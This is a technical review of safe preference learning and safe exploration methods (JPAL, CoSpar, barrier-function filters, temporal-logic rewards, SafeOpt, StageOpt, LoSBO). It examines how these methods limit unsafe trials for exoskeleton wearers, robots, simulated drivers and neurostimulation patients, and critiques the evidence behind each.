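A flag or a yes-or-no label comes after the trial, but in JPAL, the method from *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), people give feedback before the program acts. The program proposes two actions, and the respondent says which is better and adds a warning if at least one would be fatal. The warning gives the preference more weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, choosing the first action for an ordinary reason counts as 0.75, and choosing it because the second is unsafe counts as 1.

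In the fuller version, JPAL-HA, the program also follows a warning with questions about other actions from the same position, such as whether a different move would have been safe. It then takes the best safe action it has found, so the respondent can mark a danger that the machine never enters. To limit the number of questions, the program asks less often in positions it has already asked about. In the stricter of two settings, it asks with a probability of 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of earlier queries from that position, so after ten queries the probability is about 60%.

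Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. Over 1,000 simulated training runs, an earlier method that asked for preferences without reasons averaged 0.07 deaths per run. Adding reasons reduced this to 0.04, and adding the follow-up questions reduced it to 0.02. Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, had at least 20 deaths in a run, so most of the reduction in deaths came from asking a person before acting, whether or not the person gave reasons. Reasons alone raised the average number of questions before an action from 26 to 31, and the follow-up questions brought it back to 26, probably because the program mapped the water sooner.

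Eight people then trained a small wheeled robot on the same layout, taking about five minutes on average. They also did the task on a computer, where they averaged 3 minutes 45 seconds for 27 questions, or 8.3 seconds each. The paper reports 5.9 seconds per question, but that figure is based on the fastest time. For the human trial, the paper reports how long training took but does not report the number of fatal moves.

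The method relies on people recognising danger in advance. Anyone can see water on a map, but an exoskeleton wearer often can't tell whether a gait will hurt before trying it.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a later paper from the same group, adds reasons to preferences between short clips of a simulated racing car. The respondent first says whether each clip is safe, and picks the better one only if both are. These answers took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for a plain preference. After 500 queries, the car trained this way left the road significantly less often than cars trained on preferences alone, partly because it slowed down for bends. However, its driving score was significantly lower than that of one of the two preference-only versions.

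On a harder track, the respondent named the most serious hazard in each pair, which raised the average to 9.1 seconds. The researchers could then rank the hazards. When they gave grass slightly more weight than potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes.

Reasons also change which labelling mistakes matter. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with reasons got only slightly worse. But its safety collapsed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. People may agree more about danger than about quality. A second person labelled the same 600 pairs and disagreed with the first on 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, against 23% of the others. Both had skipped 172 pairs, many of them ambiguous. A car on the grass is also easier to recognise than an uncomfortable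 gait.

### Choosing what to ask

| Answer | What the respondent has to do | What the program learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Compare two trials | Which one has the higher reward | Whether either was acceptable |
| Ordinal label | Keep several categories consistent | Roughly how good or bad a trial was | Differences within a category |
| Crash flag | Reject a trial | That its reward is below that of every acceptable trial | How bad it was, and why |
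| Two yes-or-no labels | Judge every trial twice | Whether it was infeasible or only disappointing | How far it was from the limit |
| Preference with a reason | Compare two options and recognise danger | Which options to avoid because they are unsafe | Dangers the respondent cannot foresee |

Flagging takes the least effort from the respondent, who has only one boundary to keep consistent and can ignore the button most of the time. But CrashPBO treats every unflagged trial as acceptable. If a tired or polite respondent fails to flag a dreadful trial, the program ranks it above every crash and rates similar trials higher too. C-GLISp avoids this by requiring an explicit answer each time, which adds two questions per trial.

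A reason takes longer to give, but it can cover trials that nobody has made. If a wearer flags a gait, the program lowers its estimates only for similar gaits. If the wearer adds that the step was too long, a program designed to use that reason could avoid all longer steps, even in very different gaits that the flag would barely affect. But if the wearer is wrong about the cause, the program would exclude comfortable gaits that nobody had tried.

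## What can designers rule out before the first question?

A program that relies on ratings and flags can steer away from a bad trial only after a respondent has gone through a similar one, or at least seen one coming. Designers can spare people some of these trials by deciding in advance what a trial may involve. They can limit the settings the program chooses from, add a filter that corrects the machine's commands while it moves, or write safety rules as formulas and check each behaviour against them. All of these methods require designers to describe the danger in quantities a machine can measure, which is much easier for a collision than for discomfort.

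### A library of stable gaits

Most of the studies described so far limit the program's choices in some way, if only by fixing the ends of each range. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) went further in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* by letting their algorithm, CoSpar, propose only gaits from a library they had computed beforehand. CoSpar looks for one wearer's favourite gait on Atalante, the exoskeleton that Li and colleagues later used for ROIAL.

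To make each gait in the library, an optimiser searches for joint movements that settle into a cycle repeating with every foot strike and that respect physical limits, such as a given step length. This search takes too long to run between trials, so researchers compute gaits for a grid of values beforehand and let the program pick from them. The library is a stricter limit than a range for each parameter, because a step length and a step duration can both be within range but unstable together. A combination enters the library only if the optimiser has found a stable gait for it.

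Three non-disabled people each walked in 20 trials. The library held 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, spaced about 7 millimetres apart based on the differences users could notice. The wearers decided when to end each trial, so nobody had to stay in an unpleasant gait for a fixed time. After each trial, they compared it with the previous one and could ask for a longer or shorter step. Within five trials, CoSpar had narrowed its estimate to a fairly small range of step lengths. At the end, each person walked in the gaits that the model rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which, and all three people ranked them in the predicted order. Random rankings would match all three times in about one of 216 attempts. One of the three people then repeated the experiment with 150 combinations of step length and duration and 90 combinations of step length and width,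 and the rankings matched again.

That final check made each wearer walk with the gait the model rated worst. Li and colleagues later avoided testing gaits predicted to be "very bad". The library makes testing the lowest-rated gait easier to defend, because the optimiser had found even that gait to be stable.

But a stable gait can still feel unsafe. Stability concerns whether the machine keeps walking. Tucker and colleagues write that nobody understands well how the optimiser's parameters relate to what users like. The gaits in the ROIAL study were stable too, but the wearers strongly disliked some of them. The stability result also assumes that the controller makes the exoskeleton follow the planned motion properly. This could be harder if the wearer tenses up or leans unexpectedly, and a frightened wearer seems more likely to do both.

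A limit can also exclude something good. The wearer who took part in all three experiments liked longer steps. If their ideal step was longer than 18 centimetres, feedback could not have revealed it. Widening the library is hard because each new parameter multiplies its size, from 15 gaits in the main experiment to 1,750 in the ROIAL study. Tucker and colleagues suggest that future versions could generate new gaits instead of choosing from a library. To keep the advance check, the program would then have to run it on every new gait before the trial.

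### A filter that corrects the machine as it moves

A setting that is harmless in an empty room may be dangerous next to a staircase, so a fixed list of approved settings is of limited use for a robot that moves around. A safety filter checks each command while the robot is moving and replaces any that fails a safety condition with the closest command that passes.

The condition usually comes from a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in every safe state. The filter requires that

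rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α controls how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance, h, which is its distance to an obstacle minus a required margin. If h is 0.5 metres and α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter leaves a command of 0.6 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 1.5 to 1. When h has fallen to 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and if h is zero, the robot may not get any closer. A robot that started with 0.5 metres of spare distance and always moved at the limit would have about 7 centimetres left after one second and less than 1 centimetre after two, but h would never reach zero.

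This works if the robot knows where the obstacle is and moves exactly as commanded. Neither is quite true of a real robot, so Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, add further margins. For a robot heading straight for the obstacle in the example, their condition reduces to

approach speed ≤ (α × h − φ − a) / (1 + b)

A higher φ allows for larger errors in the robot's movement. Higher a and b allow for larger errors in the measured position of the obstacle, and b matters more when the command is large. With φ = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the speed limit at half a metre falls from 1 to about 0.67 metres per second. In the full version, b also applies to turning, so a high value can make the robot less likely to steer around the obstacle.

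Designers can calculate values of a and b large enough for the worst possible measurement error. Cosner and colleagues found that such values make a robot too cautious to be useful, and engineers usually adjust them by hand. The researchers instead have a program adjust the values, guided by a person's opinion of how the robot behaves.

### Learning how cautious the filter should be

The Safety-Aware LineCoSpar algorithm searches 13,310 combinations of α, φ, a and b. In each round, the robot tries three of them. The respondent compares the trials for performance and labels each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm combines both kinds of answer into one reward function with a single threshold, on the assumption that an unsafe trial is always worse than a safe one.

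The program picks the first three settings at random. In later rounds, it draws a random line through the best setting so far and considers only settings close to the line, plus those it has already tried, so it doesn't have to update its estimates for all 13,310 settings. The program then applies ROIAL's exclusion rule and uses Thompson sampling to choose three of the settings that remain.

Cosner and colleagues set the threshold at 0 and λ, the caution parameter, at −0.5, so the search has to spread outwards from settings that earned good answers, as it does with ROIAL's cautious setting. On artificial reward functions, averaged over 50 runs, this reduced unsafe trials and hardly affected how close the program came to the best setting.

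They then tuned the filter on a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, which had to walk between obstacles to a goal. They ran 30 rounds, or 90 trials, in simulation, with the measured position of each obstacle off by 10 centimetres. The robot then did seven rounds in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, and each set ended when the user was satisfied. The paper refers to a single user throughout.

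| Parameter | Range searched | Worst-case setting | Preferred in simulation | Preferred indoors | Preferred outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 to 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| φ | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a | 0 to 1 | 0.065 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 to 0.05 | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.02 |

In simulation, the robot stayed safe with the worst-case setting but failed to make progress towards the goal. With the learned setting it got through, and Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations. A violation means that h fell below zero, not necessarily that the robot collided with something, because their h requires extra distance whenever the robot is facing an obstacle. They don't say in the text how many trials the user labelled unsafe.

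### Is an unsafe trial merely undesirable?

Cosner and colleagues argue that they can be less strict about avoiding unsafe trials than safe exploration methods are, because the filter runs during every trial. Any positive values of the four parameters give the robot some protection against imperfect movement and measurement errors, so the researchers consider a bad setting undesirable rather than catastrophic.

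"Some protection" can be very little, though, and the search range includes zero for φ, a and b. The setting the user preferred indoors has b = 0. The worst-case value of b, 0.485, is almost ten times the highest value the program could choose. That value depends on the measurement error and the shape of h, not on the other three parameters, so no combination in the search met the condition for the guarantee, and the theorem gave no protection during the tuning. This doesn't prove that any of the combinations was dangerous, because the condition is deliberately pessimistic.

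The user's choices also drifted towards less protection. If a and b are large enough, the theory limits how far h can fall below zero when the robot's actual motion differs from the command by at most δ:

largest shortfall = δ² / (4 × α × φ)

For a difference of 0.3 metres per second, this comes to about 1 centimetre with the indoor setting and 4.5 centimetres with the outdoor one. At φ = 0 there is no limit. The user presumably chose the outdoor setting because the robot walked well with it on that patch of grass, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a rare large slip.

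The situation probably did more than the filter to make these trials tolerable. The researchers capped the robot's forward speed at 0.3 metres per second, the obstacles stood still, and the user was judging a small robot from outside. The argument would be much weaker for someone strapped into the machine, and Cosner and colleagues name assistive devices as a future application. A barrier function could keep an exoskeleton's knee within a safe range of angles, for example, but it is much harder to write one that keeps the user from feeling about to fall.

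### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

A robot can check its distance to an obstacle at any moment. But many traffic rules are about the order of events, so a snapshot of a car's speed and position can't show whether it obeyed a stop sign. Engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language that combines measurable conditions with words such as "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until".

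Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use it to learn how people want to be driven without learning their bad habits. As they point out, drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, which is illegal. Their formula for the stop sign is, in words:

eventually always (the car is in the stopping area and its speed is 0), and always (its speed is at least 0)

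The first formula requires the car to eventually stop in the right place and stay there, and never to roll backwards. The second formula covers a pedestrian crossing. If a pedestrian is present and the car has not yet passed the crossing, the car must stay short of it until the pedestrian has gone, and keep below a set speed.

A computer can also score how well a drive satisfies a formula. Each condition has a margin, which is positive if the drive meets the condition and negative if it doesn't. For "and" and "always", the score is the lowest margin, because one failure breaks the rule. For "or" and "eventually", it is the highest, because one success is enough. The overall score is positive for a drive that obeys the rule and negative for one that breaks it.

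Karagulle and colleagues turn this score into a reward function by multiplying the parts of the formula by positive weights, which they learn from preferences. Suppose the rule is to keep a minimum distance from pedestrians and stay below a speed limit. Each margin below is the smallest during the drive.

| Drive | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 3 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 3 |
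|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The weights can represent a preference for A over B or for B over A. No positive weights can make C the preferred option, even though it keeps the greatest distance, because it breaks the speed limit and a negative number multiplied by a positive weight stays negative. If a respondent prefers C, the program cannot fit that answer, so it looks for weights that agree with as many of the other answers as possible.

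An exact condition, such as a speed of 0, can't be met by a margin, so every car that stops properly would score 0, whether its stop was smooth or abrupt. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a signal worth plus infinity if the condition is met and minus infinity if it isn't. A car that never stops then scores minus infinity, while one that does gets its score from the rest of the formula.

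How the program learns the weights also matters. One version adjusted them gradually, which requires smooth approximations of the lowest and highest margins. The researchers warn that too much smoothing could undermine the guarantee. The other version tried 1,000 random sets of weights for each batch of training data and kept a good one. It was faster and predicted answers about the stop sign slightly better, at 77.0% against 72.4%.

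### Do respondents see the rule-breaking drives?

Ranking violations last protects the people who later share the road with the car. It does not by itself protect respondents, because a program could still show them a frightening violation and then disregard any answer that favours it. To protect respondents, designers have to decide separately which drives to show.

Karagulle and colleagues asked people only about drives that obeyed the formula. For each of the two traffic situations, they simulated 100 such drives and made 50 pairs. Eight people per situation, all aged 25 to 35, chose the drive they preferred in each pair. The researchers trained on 35 pairs and tested on the other 15, over ten random splits. The weighted formula correctly predicted 77.0% of the test answers for the stop sign and 91.4% for the pedestrian crossing. Two standard methods predicted 76 to 77% and 88 to 89%,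 so restricting the reward to a formula did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The researchers used rule-breaking drives only to train and test the models. Using one participant's answers about the stop sign, they tested each model on 100 pairs of drives, in which one drive obeyed the rule and the other broke it. The standard methods, trained only on lawful drives, chose the lawful drive in 40% and 31% of pairs, worse than chance. Adding 50 mixed pairs to their training data raised these figures to 87% and 100%. The weighted formula scored 100% both times, but that score was guaranteed, so it only confirms that the software works. The more useful finding is that a reward model can learn to favour violations because respondents never saw any. The formula lets researchers withhold those drives from respondents without causing this particular error.

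In a follow-up conference paper, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues responded to complaints that a fixed list of 50 comparisons was too long by having a program choose the questions actively. The program starts with many possible sets of weights, all equally likely, and picks the pair of drives with the greatest information gain. It chooses only from drives that satisfy the formula, so it never asks about a violation, however informative the question would be. It also calculates the scores for every drive in advance to keep the session fast.

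Participants experienced these drives in an immersive simulator, where a near miss would have been more unpleasant than on a small screen. The situations were a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of those held back for validation, or 86% when the researchers counted only high-confidence predictions. This is reasonable, but the gap between training and validation suggests that the program partly fitted inconsistent answers.

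Withholding drives in this way is easy in a simulator because the computer can calculate exactly what will happen before anyone sees the drive. With a real car, the computer can check only the planned drive, and the actual drive may not go as planned.

A lawful drive can also be frightening. The pedestrian formula does not limit braking, so a car could approach at the permitted speed and brake hard just short of the crossing without breaking the rule. A designer could add a limit, but would then have to decide for every passenger how hard is too hard, which is the kind of question that preference learning is meant to answer.

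### What the formulas can't express

Guaranteed safety rules out most rankings, and it is supposed to. With three lawful drives and two violations, there are 120 ways to rank all five but at most 12 that put the lawful ones first. Whether weights can produce all the acceptable rankings is a separate problem, which Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examine mathematically. (WSTL stands for weighted signal temporal logic.)

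In the researchers' simplest example, the formula joins two conditions with "and", and there are four compliant behaviours. The first has a large margin on one condition and a small one on the other, the last has the reverse, and the two in between are compromises. They report that the weights can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings, but a direct calculation gives 6. No weights can put both extremes above both compromises. So the formula cannot represent the safe preference of a passenger who is happy for the car either to give pedestrians a very wide berth or to go very slowly, but dislikes a bit of each.

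Joining two copies of the formula with "or" leaves the rule unchanged but gives the program more weights, and it can then produce all 24 rankings. Joining them with "and" also adds weights but doesn't help. In a robot navigation task, a realistic formula could not produce every ranking of a set of similar trajectories, although it could for a different, larger set. So if a respondent's answers don't fit, the problem may be the formula rather than the respondent.

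Even with more computing power, learning still depends on a well-chosen formula. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaces random sampling with an exact search for the weights that fit the most answers. It first drops the parts of the formula that cannot affect a behaviour's score. It then takes logarithms, which turn the products of weights into sums that standard optimisation software can handle. The weights stay positive, so the safety guarantee still holds.

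They tested this without any new respondents. In a simulated navigation task with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the robot's route, but the formula still required it to avoid the unsafe area. For a harder test, they wrote a formula for good performance in a Formula 1 race and learned its weights from three past races at Monza. When cars that failed to finish were included, the exact method ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly for the 2025 race, compared with an average of 78.8% for random sampling. When those cars were excluded, the exact method fitted the old races better but did no better on the new one, with 81.7% correct compared with 82.5% for random sampling.

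When the researchers removed the condition about lap times, the formula fitted the old races even better, at 90.2%, but its accuracy on the 2025 race fell to 64.7%. This racing example isn't direct evidence about safety, but it shows how a missing condition can go unnoticed in the training data. In a safety formula, a missing condition would be worse, because drives that broke the unwritten rule would count as compliant and the program could show them to respondents.

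Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs experts who can write these formulas, and they plan to have language models translate descriptions in ordinary language into formulas. More designers could then use the method, including some who could not spot a mistranslated rule by reading the formula.

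## Can a system guarantee that it never tries an unsafe option on a person?

A designer can write a formula that keeps a simulated car out of a crossing, but cannot specify in advance how much current will hurt a particular patient. Stimulators for the spinal cord and brain need different settings for different people, and a bad trial may harm the patient. Safe exploration methods start from settings known to be safe and widen the range only as far as the evidence allows. If their assumptions hold, the chance of even one unsafe trial in the whole session stays below a level the designer chooses.

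*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these methods. The program tries one setting at a time and receives a noisy score for it. It looks for the setting with the highest reward, but every setting it tries must have a true reward above a fixed threshold.

### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

In a hypothetical example, a program can adjust the current of a patient's stimulator. The safety margin is the patient's comfort score minus the lowest acceptable score, so a setting with a negative margin is unsafe. The clinicians already know that 2 milliamps (mA) is safe, so the program can start there.

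After each trial, the program fits a Gaussian process to the scores and calculates an interval for every setting, from β standard deviations below the predicted mean to β above it. The lower end is a pessimistic estimate and the upper end is an optimistic one. If β is large enough, all the true values lie inside their intervals with high probability. The program keeps only the overlap between each new interval and the previous one, so the intervals can shrink but never widen.

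The program also needs a limit, L, on how fast safety can change between settings (a Lipschitz constant). It admits a new setting if, for some setting it has already admitted,

lower bound − L × distance ≥ threshold

Suppose the margin at 2 mA is at least 0.6, and the designer assumes that it falls by at most 0.5 per mA. The margin can't reach zero until the current rises by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 mA, so the program allows every setting up to 3.2 mA.

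To choose the next trial, the program considers only admitted settings that might be the best one or might enlarge the safe set. A setting might be the best if its optimistic estimate is at least as high as every pessimistic estimate. It might enlarge the set if its optimistic estimate, supposing it were true, would admit something new. Say the current changes in steps of 0.2 mA, so 3.4 mA is the first setting outside the set, and the estimates after a few trials are as follows:

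| Setting | Estimated margin | Might be the best? | Might admit 3.4 mA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mA | 0.70 to 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 2 mA | 0.60 to 0.65 | No | No |
| 3 mA | 0.10 to 0.50 | No | Yes |

The program picks 3 mA, the candidate with the widest interval. If the trial raises the pessimistic estimate there to 0.4, the program allows every current up to 3.8 mA. So a patient may spend much of the session at currents that are safe but barely comfortable, because those are the ones that can extend the range.

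Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every trial is safe and the program eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach. This guarantee covers the whole session, which is much stricter than limiting the risk of each trial. If each trial had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a session of 100 trials would have a 63% chance of including at least one unsafe trial.

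The program may be unable to reach the best setting. If painful electrode patterns separate two groups of comfortable ones, the program stays in the group where it started.

In simulations on 100 random functions, each with 100 safe starting points, SafeOpt very rarely tried anything below the threshold. The researchers also tested it on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt first recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. A standard method with no safety rule recommended a wider range of films, and the user had rated its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, below the threshold.

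### When safety and benefit are different things

The original SafeOpt uses one function for both safety and reward. This makes sense for films, where the only harm is that the user dislikes the recommendation, but it doesn't suit the stimulator. If comfort falls as the current rises, a program that maximises comfort will settle on the lowest current, whether or not that helps the patient.

Other researchers soon extended SafeOpt to handle safety conditions separate from the reward, but their version still alternated between enlarging the safe set and improving within it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) splits these tasks into two consecutive stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, uses one Gaussian process for the reward and another for each safety condition, and it admits a setting to the safe set only if it meets all the conditions.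 The first stage only enlarges the safe set, always trying the most uncertain of the settings that could extend it. This stage ends after a fixed number of trials, or earlier if the remaining uncertainty about those settings is small. The second stage searches the safe set for the highest reward and can use almost any optimisation method, including one that learns from preferences.

The split also makes the questions easier. Sui and colleagues suggest asking a patient only about comfort in the first stage, so that nobody has to measure comfort and benefit at the same time.

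In tests on 30 combinations of artificial safety and reward functions for each type of problem, with ten safe starting points per combination, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good setting sooner. However, its first stage could take up to 80 of the 100 trials. For a patient, this could mean a long series of trials near the limit of comfort, some of them in parts of the range where the treatment has no effect.

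### What the guarantee needs

Someone has to supply at least one setting that really is safe for this patient. A setting that was safe for earlier patients is a reasonable guess, but sensitivity differs from person to person.

The guarantee also requires the smoothness assumption to be right. Suppose the margin at 2 mA is exactly 0.6, but safety falls by 1.0 per mA instead of the assumed 0.5. The true limit is then 2.6 mA, but the program has accepted every current up to 3.2 mA as safe. If it tries 3 mA next, the margin is −0.4, and the guarantee fails at the first step. The program does not detect the error beforehand because it uses the slope the designer entered without checking it.

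A careful designer could assume a steeper slope, such as 2 per mA, but the program could then go no further than 2.3 mA after the first trial and would need many small steps to reach a useful current. And no slope is steep enough to account for a sudden change. If a seizure starts at a certain current with no loss of comfort below it, comfort scores can't show how close the program is to that current.

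The program also needs a safety measurement from every trial. As with exoskeleton gaits, comfort ratings can miss an injury that doesn't hurt.

Finally, the patient's response to each setting has to stay the same over time. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt makes this assumption, which may not hold for people in rehabilitation. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025), a review of implanted stimulators, raises a similar problem with letting patients compare settings the way they would try on glasses, because their condition and needs change. Such changes matter more for SafeOpt than for ROIAL, which re-estimates its excluded region every round. SafeOpt's safe set only grows, so a setting admitted in the first week is still available in the tenth, even if the patient has become more sensitive.

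### The bounds that programs actually use

Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee depends on β, and the theory calls for very large values. The original SafeOpt proof uses

β = √(2B + 300 × γ × log³(t / δ))

Here t is the trial number, δ is the accepted chance of failure, γ measures how much the trials so far could reveal about the function, and B limits how complicated the function can be. If B and γ are both 1 and δ is 1%, β is about 314 by the tenth trial. The intervals would then extend about 314 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the program would almost never admit a new setting.

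Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has set β by a rule of thumb instead. Published values include 2, 3 and 4, which can work well in practice but invalidate the proof. A β of 2 is as strict as a λ of −2 in ROIAL's exclusion rule.

To see how much this matters, the researchers created 100 artificial functions and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each one. Besides the usual β of 2, they tested a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from a newer and much tighter formula. The formula requires a figure for the function's complexity, and the correct figure here was 10. The table also shows LoSBO, their proposed repair. Performance is 100% for the best possible setting and 0% for one exactly at the safety threshold.

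| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Complexity set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Correct complexity (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Complexity set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With β = 2, about one run in 25 included an unsafe trial, but the risk varied widely between functions and was more than one in four for the worst. If each function stood for a patient, a rule of thumb that had worked well for most patients could still fail badly for the next one.

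The correct complexity figure prevented every unsafe trial, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling it as a precaution left more than two-thirds of the runs stuck. In practice, nobody would know which figure to use. The figure is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a kind of total energy that is higher for functions that fluctuate rapidly. Fiedler and colleagues searched the mathematical literature and found no way to derive a usable limit on this norm from realistic knowledge, except in trivial cases. A clinician may have some idea how quickly pain rises with current, but wouldn't know the norm of a pain function.

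### A guarantee with fewer assumptions

LoSBO therefore doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It admits a setting if, for some earlier trial,

measured value − E − L × distance ≥ threshold

where E is the largest possible measurement error. In the stimulator example, a measured margin of 0.7 with an error of at most 0.1 gives the same lower bound of 0.6, and so the same limit of 3.2 mA. The Gaussian process still helps choose which admitted setting to try, but a poor choice there only slows the search. If the starting point, L and E are all correct, no trial is unsafe. This is a certainty, where SafeOpt offers only a high probability.

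Fiedler and colleagues advise considering a value of E up to twice the real maximum error. A setting just above the threshold is safe, but measurement error could make it appear to be below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. A larger E avoids these false alarms.

The proof guaranteed LoSBO's zeros in the table, so they are less impressive than they look. The researchers calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for a patient. The program can't safely estimate L as it goes along either, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. The wrong slope in the stimulator example would make LoSBO fail just as easily as SafeOpt.

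A maximum error is also easier to state for a sensor than for a person. A patient who misunderstands the scale or presses the wrong button can be wrong by the whole length of the scale. If the designer sets E that high, the program can't admit any new options.

LoSBO also comes without a proof that it will find a good setting. The researchers suspect that it would fail to do so in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments. Like SafeOpt, it works on a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. The researchers also propose a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that keeps the safety rule but needs no grid.

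### Spinal cord stimulation

The SafeOpt paper includes a medical test on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries. Sui and colleagues used measurements from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, and had the program choose among the configurations. The program tried to maximise activity in the lower-limb muscles, and the researchers set a minimum level of activity as the safety threshold. The method with no safety rule soon went below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations. The researchers chose this threshold partly because bad configurations are often painful. However, muscle activity is at best an indirect sign of pain, and a strong contraction may also hurt.

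StageOpt has been tested on a patient with tetraplegia, a paralysis that affects all four limbs, in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. A 32-channel electrode array delivered the stimulation. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use and learned the reward from comparisons between patterns. For each pattern, the researchers then searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. Sui and colleagues don't say in the main text who set the safety threshold, or whether the patient or a clinician made the comparisons.

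StageOpt reportedly tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 trials its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

This is encouraging, and the human trial is much longer than any of the exoskeleton studies. Zero unsafe trials out of 564 would make a true rate above about 0.5% unlikely if the trials were independent, but they weren't, because they all involved the same person and many similar patterns. The narrow range of amplitudes may also partly explain the absence of unsafe trials, since the researchers limited the strength of the current separately from StageOpt. The comparison with the physicians has a different weakness. A patient who practises gripping for ten weeks may improve whatever the settings, which would make later patterns look better than earlier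 ones.

### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation delivers current through electrodes implanted in the brain. According to *SAFE-OPT* (2024), which presents an algorithm with a confusingly similar name, clinicians usually find each patient's settings through months of trial and error while monitoring symptoms and side effects. Conventional optimisation could be faster but might cause dangerous side effects during the search, so the algorithm adds safety constraints.

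Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) automated the process for people with Parkinson's disease and essential tremor. In their system, described in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, a smartwatch measures the patient's tremor and a program changes the settings in response. Fiedler and colleagues count this work among the applications of SafeOpt and its variants. The watch spares patients from rating every setting, and its errors are easier to bound than a person's. But it measures the benefit and can't detect side effects such as a tingling face, so the safety signal has to come from elsewhere, such as the patient's reports or a maximum set by a clinician.

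Standard optimisation may be especially unsuitable here. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (2025) describes simulations based on typical effects of stimulation and drugs in neurology and psychiatry. Most of these effects are small, and standard methods performed poorly on them because they kept returning to the edges of the permitted range, where the model's uncertainty was too high. Correcting this substantially improved the results, and should also make the trials milder when the edge of the range is the strongest stimulation. This matters because slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The paper also argues against fixing one minimum and maximum for each parameter, since the safe region may have a more complicated shape and differs between patients.

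*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025) tested live stimulation on six rats. A program adjusted the amplitude while the rats did a task that tests flexible thinking. It updated its model after every response and chose the next amplitude 3.5 seconds into the pause that followed. For all six rats, it settled on a non-zero amplitude that shortened reaction times and was similar to the one the researchers found by testing the whole range. The program optimised only reaction time. Faster responses may reflect clearer thinking, but they don't show that the stimulation was comfortable.

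*Fuzzing the brain* (2026) stress-tests machine-learned controllers for retinal and brain implants without asking the patient anything. To find out whether the controllers would ever produce a dangerous pattern, the researchers checked their output against fixed electrical limits. Some limits apply to the whole device, such as the total current at any moment, and others to a single electrode, such as its charge density. A pulse must also fit into the time available, which is 5 milliseconds at 200 pulses per second. Engineers can set these limits from what they already know about the device and the tissue, and a computer can check them before any current flows. The limits are therefore suitable for preventing damage that a patient would notice too late, but engineers can't use them to tell which permitted patterns a particular patient will find painful.

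### When is a guarantee worth its cost?

Fiedler and colleagues reserve methods like SafeOpt for cases where every violation is very serious, such as harm to a patient. If a failed trial only wastes some time, they recommend a method that allows a few failures and explores more freely. Menn and colleagues distinguish safe optimisation from constrained optimisation, which requires only the final setting to be acceptable. That is fine in a simulation, but a patient also experiences every setting tried before the final one.

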